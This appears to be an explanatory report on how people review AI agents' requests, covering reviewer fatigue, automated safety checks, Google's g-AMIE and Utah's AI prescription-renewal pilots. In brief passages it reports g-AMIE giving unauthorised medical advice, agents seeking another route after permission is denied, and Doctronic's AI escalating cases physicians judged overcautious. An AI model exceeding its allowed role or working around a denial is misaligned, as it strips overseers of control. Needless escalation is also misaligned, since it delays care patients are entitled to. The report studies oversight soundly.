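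Finding the best plan for many tasks takes too much computation, so the paper's method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other by sharing one person, then adds up these estimates to choose the next step. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its results were on average 0.07% worse than the best possible. On average, it did 18% to 31% better than three simple rules, such as always asking about the most important task.

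Most of that saving came from planning each task well. A policy that did this but ignored the competition for the person's attention cost only about 1% more than the pairwise method in these small sets. The gap grew to about 12% with 48 tasks, so coordination matters most to people who run many agents.

The researchers also had language-model agents carry out purchasing tasks, four at a time, with a scripted person. When the person was available in a quarter of the periods and searches were expensive, coordination saved an average of 11% compared with the policy that ignored competition. Results varied widely across the ten sets of tasks, but the model predicted a similar saving of about 9%.

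These results apply to questions about facts. The clinic's agent could search the record for missed doses while it waits for a nurse, and withdraw its question if it finds them. But a request for permission has to stay in the queue until the person answers. The model also assumes that every answer is correct, however many questions the person has already answered.

### Hurried approvals

Reviewers can shorten a queue by spending less time on each request. If the two specialists with separate queues cut their average review time from ten minutes to five, the mean time to an answer would fall from 60 minutes to about nine. A manager who looked only at response times would see a large improvement, even if the specialists had stopped reading the files.

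Software developers already get enough requests from agents to show how people respond to them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission but reject 39% of the whole plans it presents. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate is not by itself a sign of carelessness.

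A test with a known right answer is more informative. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

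Anthropic ran this test on its own product and published the figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most developers. The catch rate was low even early in a session, which suggests that fatigue was only part of the problem.

Evidence from real projects supports the same conclusion but has more possible explanations. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects in 2025. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers had not become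 more lenient overall.

The agents' code may have improved, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments, but Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality. They favour habit as the explanation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. That is weak evidence, since people comment less on code they have no objection to.

The median time between a submission and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because submissions waited longer rather than because reviewers read them more carefully. Response time is therefore misleading, because a fast answer may be careless and a slow one may have spent most of the time in a queue.

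People also avoid the requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Of these, 105 involved user review, and in 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking. Another problem was that some requests showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when short of time.

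Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what a reviewer's limited capacity could mean for the number of escalations. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews. Each further review lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. Turan applied this model to 125 actions by a coding agent, many of them deliberately hard to judge.

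| Reviews before fatigue begins | Share of actions escalated at the safest setting | Dangerous actions let through at that setting | Dangerous actions let through if the agent escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the simulation, escalating everything is less safe because harmless actions tire the reviewer before some of the dangerous ones arrive. This result follows from an assumed fatigue curve, which Turan did not fit to data from real people. The safest setting still escalates at least about two-thirds of the actions, because the software that scored their risk was often wrong. The simulation therefore supports asking less often only where the agent can tell which actions are harmless.

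### What each remedy gives up

The most direct way to reduce the load is to set a risk threshold below which the agent acts without asking. In the queue example, removing two of the ten requests an hour would halve the mean time in the separate queues, from 60 minutes to 30. A threshold could also save a lot of money. Pan's article in The Business Times cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent.

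The drawback is that nobody sees the errors in cases below the threshold. If the threshold also moves with the queue, as in Saketos's method, two patients with the same risk may get different treatment because one wrote on a busy evening. A clinic should at least set a fixed level of risk above which a person always decides. Low-risk cases also still need any approvals that serve another purpose, such as a patient's consent.

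Users can set their own thresholds as standing rules, but these may not protect them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the participants had asked for. Some participants approved each action separately, while others first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

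The rules cut the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9. But about 60% of the unwanted actions went ahead under the rules, compared with about 40% when people had to approve each action. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and most of the unwanted actions went ahead because participants approved them when asked, so having fewer requests did not make them more careful. Yan also found no reliable saving in total time after counting the time spent setting up the rules.

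Another option is to let low-risk actions go ahead and have someone check a random sample. Suppose the clinic's agent takes 1,000 such actions with an error rate of 1%, and a clinician checks 100 of them. On average, the sample contains one of the ten errors. The other nine go unnoticed, and if the check comes after the action, the one the clinician finds may already have done harm.

Sampling is much better at detecting a change. If the agent's error rate rose to 4%, a sample of 100 would contain at least one error about 98% of the time. Random checks also show how reliable the agent is on cases it would not have referred, and they give reviewers a similar mix of cases so that they can be compared fairly.

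Shared pools shorten the wait but weaken the match between case and reviewer, as the two specialists showed. A pool can also spread the work so that nobody reviews hundreds of requests in a row. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and having someone else check long runs of approvals from one person. In medicine, rotation slows reviews because a doctor who is new to the patient needs longer to read the file.

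Automated checks reduce the load on experts by doing part of the review. In Anthropic's system, software reviews each action and blocks those it judges risky, and the agent then tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking for approval. The software missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the test, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. In the clinic, such a check could block an unsafe dose before it reached the doctor, but the doctor would still have to approve the remaining doses.

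An agent can also refuse to act when no suitable reviewer has time. Anthropic's system has a category of actions, such as sending private data to an outside destination, that the automated check should never approve. A refusal needs no reviewer, but it blocks some actions that would have been fine. A refusal also works only if the agent accepts it, and *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another way to proceed after a user denies permission. For the blood thinner, refusing to change the dose is risky too, so the rule the clinic sets in advance for unanswered requests should also limit how long a refusal can last.

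## Two medical systems that refer decisions to doctors

The clinic with the blood thinner is invented, but two real projects have had to decide which doctor reviews an AI system's work, and for how long. Google's g-AMIE waits for a doctor's review in every case. Utah's prescription pilots start with a doctor checking every renewal, then reduce the checks in stages if the results are good enough.

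### How g-AMIE waits for a doctor

AMIE is the experimental Google system that assisted the general cardiologists in O'Sullivan's trial. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, July 2025) describes g-AMIE, a version with guardrails. It interviews patients by text but must not give them individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or a recommendation for care, such as a test, medicine or referral.

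Three AI agents share the work. The first takes the patient's history, lists possible diagnoses, asks questions to narrow the list, and gives the patient a summary to correct. The second checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains advice, up to three times. After the interview, the third writes a note in a standard medical format, with the patient's account, the measurable findings, an assessment and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient.

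A primary care doctor then sees the transcript, the note and the draft message on one screen. The doctor can edit the note and the message before either sending the message or asking for a follow-up consultation. The doctor is accountable for the decision. The review doesn't have to happen during the interview, so one doctor can work through several cases in a free hour.

### The simulated comparison

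Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE on 60 scenarios with actors as patients. Each actor played the same scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with one of 20 early-career primary care doctors, and once with one of ten nurse practitioners or ten physician assistants. The human groups followed the same rules as g-AMIE, so they also withheld advice and wrote a note and a message for an overseeing doctor. UK guidance expects physician assistants to diagnose or manage only half of the conditions in the scenarios independently.

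The overseers were 20 other primary care doctors. Each was board-certified, had more than five years' experience (the median was 12) and had supervised colleagues. They did not know who had done the interview, and the researchers told them to act as if they were responsible for the patient. Another 19 primary care doctors rated the results.

| Result | g-AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
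|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Overseer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80% | 93.3% |
| Top diagnosis correct, as scored by an AI model | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

In six of its 60 interviews, g-AMIE gave advice that no doctor had authorised. It also asked about only 64.2% of the warning signs that examiners considered important, so the overseer had no answers about the rest. The human groups asked about even fewer, 40.0% and 51.7%.

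The nurse practitioners and physician assistants did better than the early-career doctors on many measures, even though a doctor's licence is broader. The doctors were usually more confident in their assessments and plans, but independent raters did not find those parts of their notes more complete. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the nurse practitioners and physician assistants did better because they had more practice with this restricted kind of interview and, on average, more years of work.

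These results do not show that g-AMIE is better than doctors in ordinary practice. Doctors rarely interview patients by text while withholding their opinion, and Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

### What the overseers' edits changed

The overseers thought that about 40% of the sections in the notes needed edits likely to matter clinically. Their edits did not make g-AMIE's diagnoses more accurate overall. They improved the diagnoses in four of the 60 scenarios, made them worse in 13 and made no difference in the other 43. The same overseers improved the early-career doctors' diagnoses in 12 scenarios and those of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in ten. As in the earlier arithmetic, when proposals are already good, a reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more chances to introduce new ones.

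These figures may understate how useful the edits were. Overseers often added instructions to seek more urgent care, and in one published example g-AMIE's note had left out that the patient might need to go to hospital. Other edits only shortened the note, for example by deleting g-AMIE's reasons for its diagnoses, which could lower a rating without changing the treatment. The edits also didn't clearly make the management plans worse.

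Even so, the raters approved of the overseer's final decision in only half of the g-AMIE cases, compared with 40.0% and 28.3% in the human groups. The raters' most common criticism was that the overseer had not edited the note appropriately. The overseers were chosen for their certification, years of experience and history of supervising others, but these qualifications were not enough to ensure good reviews.

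Each g-AMIE review took about 60% as long as a full text consultation by a primary care doctor in an earlier AMIE study. If every case that needed a follow-up also required a full consultation, the time saved would fall from 40% to about 33%. The comparison is rough because the times come from separate studies.

Every case went to a primary care doctor for review. A plan could recommend that the patient see a specialist, and the raters judged those referrals, but the overseer had no option to pass the review to a specialist. The study therefore can't show whether any of the 60 cases needed a specialist reviewer, or whether a specialist's edits would have been better than the primary care doctor's.

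### AMIE with real patients

g-AMIE used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now several generations old, so its accuracy in the simulation is a poor guide to what a current system could do. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial in which AMIE, using Gemini 2.5, interviewed 100 real patients before their urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic between April and November 2025.

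This version told patients about possible diagnoses, and a doctor watched every chat live, ready to stop it. The doctors never had to stop one, but they stepped in with a comment three times, once to correct AMIE about the date of an operation. AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. Raters who did not know who had written each management plan found AMIE's plans about as appropriate and safe as the clinicians', but less practical and less cost-effective.

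Live supervision requires a doctor for the whole interview, so the trial tested safety rather than g-AMIE's way of saving doctors' time. It also ran into several of the routing problems from earlier sections. The researchers had excluded pregnancy, as well as mental health complaints, for which nobody had validated AMIE. Two patients whose appointments were for something else turned out during the chat to have one of these concerns. An agent that chose a reviewer based on the stated reason for the visit would have chosen wrongly for both.

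Another patient lost a telehealth appointment because she was outside Massachusetts at the time, the same licensing limit that ruled out the out-of-state haematologist.

Clinicians received the transcript, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they reported having had no chance to look at it or the summary before the appointment. When a resident saw the patient, the transcript went to the resident and not to the senior doctor who had to oversee the plan. Brodeur and colleagues chose this because it is hard to predict which senior doctor a resident will consult, but it meant that the senior doctor, who had the final say, depended on the resident's account.

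Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a larger study, planned with Included Health, a US healthcare provider. Google has also built a version of AMIE that works by video, but still describes AMIE as a research system.

### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah has gone further than Google by letting AI systems issue prescriptions that, in later stages, no doctor checks first. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend enforcement of certain state rules for a limited trial. Its first prescription pilot is with a company called Doctronic. The two signed the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* in October 2025 for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more. The system went live around the start of 2026.

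Doctronic's AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on a list of 192. It may not start a drug or change a dose, so it could not settle the invented clinic's request. The list includes the newer blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban but not warfarin, an older one whose dose depends on regular blood tests.

The AI verifies the patient's identity and reads a photograph of the old label or pill bottle. It checks Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions, for a more recent version of the prescription. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health, and either renews the prescription or escalates the case.

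Under Part 3B of the company's proposal, which is attached to the agreement, a case can reach a doctor in three ways. A pharmacist can escalate any renewal, and a patient can ask for a human review at any point. The AI must escalate when a case exceeds a set level of complexity, when information conflicts, or when the patient's condition suggests a complication from the drug. Escalated cases go to Utah-licensed physicians who work with Doctronic and are trained in the programme. If Surescripts shows a different dose, the case goes to a "provider licensed in the state of Utah", a term that may include prescribers other than physicians.

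The agreement does not require a particular speciality, a minimum amount of experience with the drug, or contact with the doctor who originally prescribed it. A question about a heart medicine can therefore go to a doctor who has the right licence but rarely uses that drug and has never met the patient.

Under the agreement, the state also will not discipline a Doctronic clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relied on the AI, provided the clinician does not deal directly with the patient or with another provider. Once doctors stop checking renewals in advance, a pharmacist can't assume that the named prescriber approved the renewal. But Doctronic must tell pharmacists that a renewal came from an AI system, and injured patients keep their right to sue.

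Utah could waive only its own rules. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law doesn't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

### Three phases and the first 250 patients

Part 3C of the proposal sets out how the review shrinks.

| Phase | Cases | Physicians' review |
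|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal decision, before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, escalated cases each quarter and the whole system each year |

Press accounts differ on the size of the first phase. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which draws on a Politico report, describes a review of the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* refers to 250 cases. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) gives the figure as 250 patients, and the agreement confirms this. The proposal refers to the "first 250 patients" in both its workflow description and part 3C, and never mentions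 a separate count for each class.

The difference matters because the list covers nine classes of drug, so counting by class would require 2,250 reviews before the AI could act first in all of them. With 250 patients in total, some drugs may get no review. Five of the 192 drugs belong to the class that prevents clots. If requests were spread evenly across the list, about seven of the 250 patients would be taking one of these. Even if the doctors found no errors in those seven cases, the error rate for that class could still be as high as 35%, by the same calculation that gave 14% for 20 perfect decisions.

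The agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often physicians agree with the AI, among other things, but doesn't set a rate that the company must reach before moving to the next phase. The state has since said that the system must demonstrate consistent safety in one phase before the next begins, so reaching 250 patients is not enough by itself. The office can also change the proposal in writing, or end the pilot at any time.

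### Five months of results

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the first five months, which were part of phase 1. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of these recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those escalations overcautious.

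The percentages have different bases, so it helps to convert them into shares of all requests.

| AI's action | Physician's view | Per 1,000 requests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 655 | 66% |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information | 65 | 6% |
| Escalated | Agreed | 193 | 19% |
| Escalated | Considered it overcautious | 87 | 9% |

The physicians therefore disagreed with the AI on about 15% of all requests, more often because it was too cautious than because it was too ready to renew. The state's office said it welcomed the AI's caution and was in no hurry to reduce it.

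The 65 renewals per 1,000 matter most for deciding whether to withdraw the review. In phase 3, they would go straight to the pharmacy, and a monthly sample of 5–10% would later include only about three to seven of them. But physicians would see about a third as many requests, made up of the 280 escalations and 36 to 72 sampled renewals.

Whether that is a good exchange depends on how many of the 65 would have harmed someone. According to *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an early status report by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic analysed cases where its system and the physicians disagreed and rated the risk in each as none, minor, or minor to moderate. About three months into the pilot, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that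 the safeguards made harm to ordinary patients unlikely.

These results are encouraging, but agreement between a doctor and an AI doesn't prove that either is right. The physicians judged whether renewal was appropriate using information the AI had gathered, so if a patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis, both could make the same mistake. Automation bias could also raise agreement if physicians saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own view. In the g-AMIE simulation, by contrast, the researchers knew the correct diagnosis for every scenario, so they could tell that some of the doctors' edits made things worse.

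### Legion's higher thresholds

Utah's second prescription pilot, with Legion Health, covers only maintenance drugs for psychiatric conditions, such as common antidepressants. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes it as narrower than Doctronic's. Legion's AI can't renew antipsychotics, benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) or any controlled substance. It must escalate at once if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks to speak to a person.

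Unlike Doctronic, Legion has numerical targets. A physician reviews the first 250 requests before the pharmacy receives the prescription, and the AI and physician must agree on more than 98% of them, which allows at most four disagreements. For the next 1,000 requests, the review comes after the pharmacy receives the prescription, and agreement must exceed 99%, which allows at most nine disagreements. Physicians then review random monthly samples. A system that barely passes could have a true disagreement rate as high as about 3.6% after the first stage or 1.6% after the second, at 95% confidence.

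Doctronic's 91% would be far below Legion's first target, since it corresponds to about 22 disagreements in 250. But this doesn't show that Doctronic's AI is worse. The 98% is a target, not a result, and several differences affect how hard it is to reach:

- Legion's patients take fewer kinds of drugs, and the strict rules for escalation remove many difficult cases before the AI recommends anything.
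- Doctronic's 91% covers only recommended renewals. If escalations count too, its agreement rate is about 85%.
- A physician who wants one more blood test counts as disagreeing with Doctronic's AI. Another pilot could count the same case as agreement with a comment.
- Some doctors ask for more tests than others, so the rate depends on the reviewers as well as on the AI.

A system can also reach a high rate of agreement with doctors while doing very little. If the physicians would have renewed the prescriptions in all of Doctronic's overcautious escalations, they would have renewed about 74% of all requests. A program that renewed every prescription without asking any questions would then agree with them about 74% of the time. Among carefully selected, stable patients, the same program might agree with doctors 95% of the time, and the remaining 5% would be the patients the review is meant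 to protect.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for its medical board, reports without giving figures that reviewing clinicians agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other. If that is right, some of the 9% would be ordinary differences between doctors rather than errors by the AI.

### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state by letter to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. They had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that a refill is a clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects and interactions and ask whether the drug still works. Without these checks, they said, patients may spend years on an outdated treatment. They also wanted people with medical backgrounds to review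 all proposals for such projects before the projects start.

The state refused the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, 2026). The division and the AI office replied that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, and that several medical professionals had examined the pilot before launch and prompted changes to it. They described the board as advisory, invited it to look at the data, and said they could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also objected that the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

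The state had the better argument against suspending the pilot in April, because a physician was approving each renewal in advance and stopping would have removed little risk. That argument applies only to phase 1, however. *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, supported the board by pointing to the later phases, in which human review becomes occasional rather than continuous.

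The board was also right that more clinicians should have seen the plan, and the best evidence is the state's own later proposals. Utah-licensed doctors or pharmacists had checked the drug list before launch and had some drugs removed, but members of the state's medicine and pharmacy boards then criticised several that remained. On 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and adding safeguards for other drugs.

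For the anti-clotting drugs apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke caused by bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations. A "yes" to any of these would send the case to a physician. The first renewal would last only 30 days, the patient would have to see a physician at around day 90, and recent laboratory results would have to be on file. Elsewhere in the memo, one defence of the pilot is that its list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That is hard to reconcile with requiring tests for drugs on the list.

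The memo is more open about missing records. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not their kidney function, their blood pressure or a hospital doctor's decision to stop a drug. The office concedes that this gap matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. It still decided not to require full records, because many adults have no regular doctor (22.1% in Utah, by one estimate) and because pharmacists and telehealth doctors already renew prescriptions with similarly limited information. Instead, Doctronic would have to recommend that patients share their records or book a free telehealth appointment, and note the reason if they declined.

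That is a reasonable argument about access to care, but it weakens the state's case for relying on physician review. A physician who sees only what the AI collected, even a heart specialist, has the authority to stop a renewal but lacks the information that would reveal a reason to do so.

The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. It wanted the malpractice waiver deleted and the cap lifted for renewal decisions. According to the state's later slides, changes to the pilot included clearer liability terms, stronger requirements on records and the removal of one drug from the list.

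The dispute was partly about who had the authority to approve the pilot. The board had clinical expertise but, as the state pointed out, only an advisory role. The AI office could approve the pilot but had to rely on outside experts to judge it. The office has since made this arrangement more formal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Call for Reviewers* (2026) invites health professionals to join a roster for reviewing proposals. According to the office's *Clinical AI Advisory Network*, clinicians and other experts advise, while the office makes every decision.

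### The October 2026 expansion

Utah announced three more clinical pilots on 5 October 2026. The law firm Holland & Knight sets out their terms in *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). August AI will renew existing prescriptions, much as Doctronic does. Expect Fitness will use AI to draw up exercise plans for pelvic floor problems. Nolla Health's AI will score acne from photographs of the face and choose a cream or other topical treatment, including for patients who have never had a prescription for it.

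Nolla's pilot is a larger step than renewing prescriptions because a first prescription can't rely on a clinician's earlier decision about the patient. Acne is a sensible place to try this because mistakes with topical treatments are usually less dangerous than mistakes with heart drugs. The review is also stricter. Two physicians will check every prescription in the first phase, and physicians will still review at least 10% of cases in the last phase.

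To reach each new phase, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with the physicians and must not miss a single "hard stop", a reason why the patient should not have the drug. The second condition helps because an agreement rate gives trivial and dangerous differences the same weight. It is a stronger test when more patients have a hard stop. If a phase had only ten such patients and the AI caught them all, its true miss rate could still be about 26%.

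The state also signed master agreements that will let two large health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, test AI tools and report back. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) quotes an Intermountain executive who expects up to 40% of today's healthcare providers to retire by 2035. If the forecast is even roughly right, having a doctor review every routine renewal will cause longer delays in other care. This is the strongest practical reason to withdraw review where the evidence allows it.

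### Which doctor reviews the case

| System | Reviewer at the start | Condition for less review | Least review planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| g-AMIE | Experienced primary care doctor | None; review is permanent | Every case |
| Doctronic | Utah-licensed physician | Consistent safety, with no set agreement rate | 5–10% of renewals a month, plus escalations |
| Legion | Licensed physician | Agreement above 98%, then above 99% | Random monthly sample, plus escalations |
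| Nolla | Two physicians | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops | At least 10% of cases, plus escalations |

g-AMIE's designers matched reviewers to the work by general field and experience, and Utah's first pilots did so mainly by licence. Legion's is specialised in its drugs and patients, but the state's summary of it asks only for a "licensed physician", not a psychiatrist. Expect Fitness's pilot comes closer to expertise matching, because licensed physical therapists will review its exercise plans in the first phase.

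Utah has put more effort into matching experts to the rules they help set than into matching them to individual patients. Pharmacists and doctors helped decide which drugs the AI may renew and which answers should trigger an escalation. In routine cases this can use scarce specialists efficiently, since a cardiologist who removes a risky heart drug from the list protects every later patient without reviewing any of them. It does less for the 280 requests in every 1,000 that the AI escalates. These are the most likely to need a specialist, but they go to whichever Doctronic physician takes the case.

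Neither project required its AI to choose between reviewers with different skills or to find one at short notice. Vedadi and colleagues recruited their reviewers in advance, and measured how long a review took but not how long a patient would wait for it to begin. Doctronic has its own network of physicians, and its agreement uses the time from request to pharmacy as a benchmark only in phase 3. A shortage of suitable reviewers would be easier to detect in phase 1, when every patient must wait for one.

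With small changes, both systems could test whether matching the doctor's specialty to the case improves decisions. Google could give the same g-AMIE notes to primary care doctors and to specialists in the relevant field, then compare their edits with the known diagnoses. Utah claims that clinicians agree with the AI as often as with each other, which implies that more than one clinician has judged at least some of the same cases. Legion could have a psychiatrist and a family doctor review the same requests without seeing the AI's recommendation, and include some invented requests that a competent reviewer should refuse. Utah would have a reason to require psychiatrists if they refused more of the invented requests without refusing more of the sound ones. If they did no better, Utah could leave them free for patients who need a psychiatrist.
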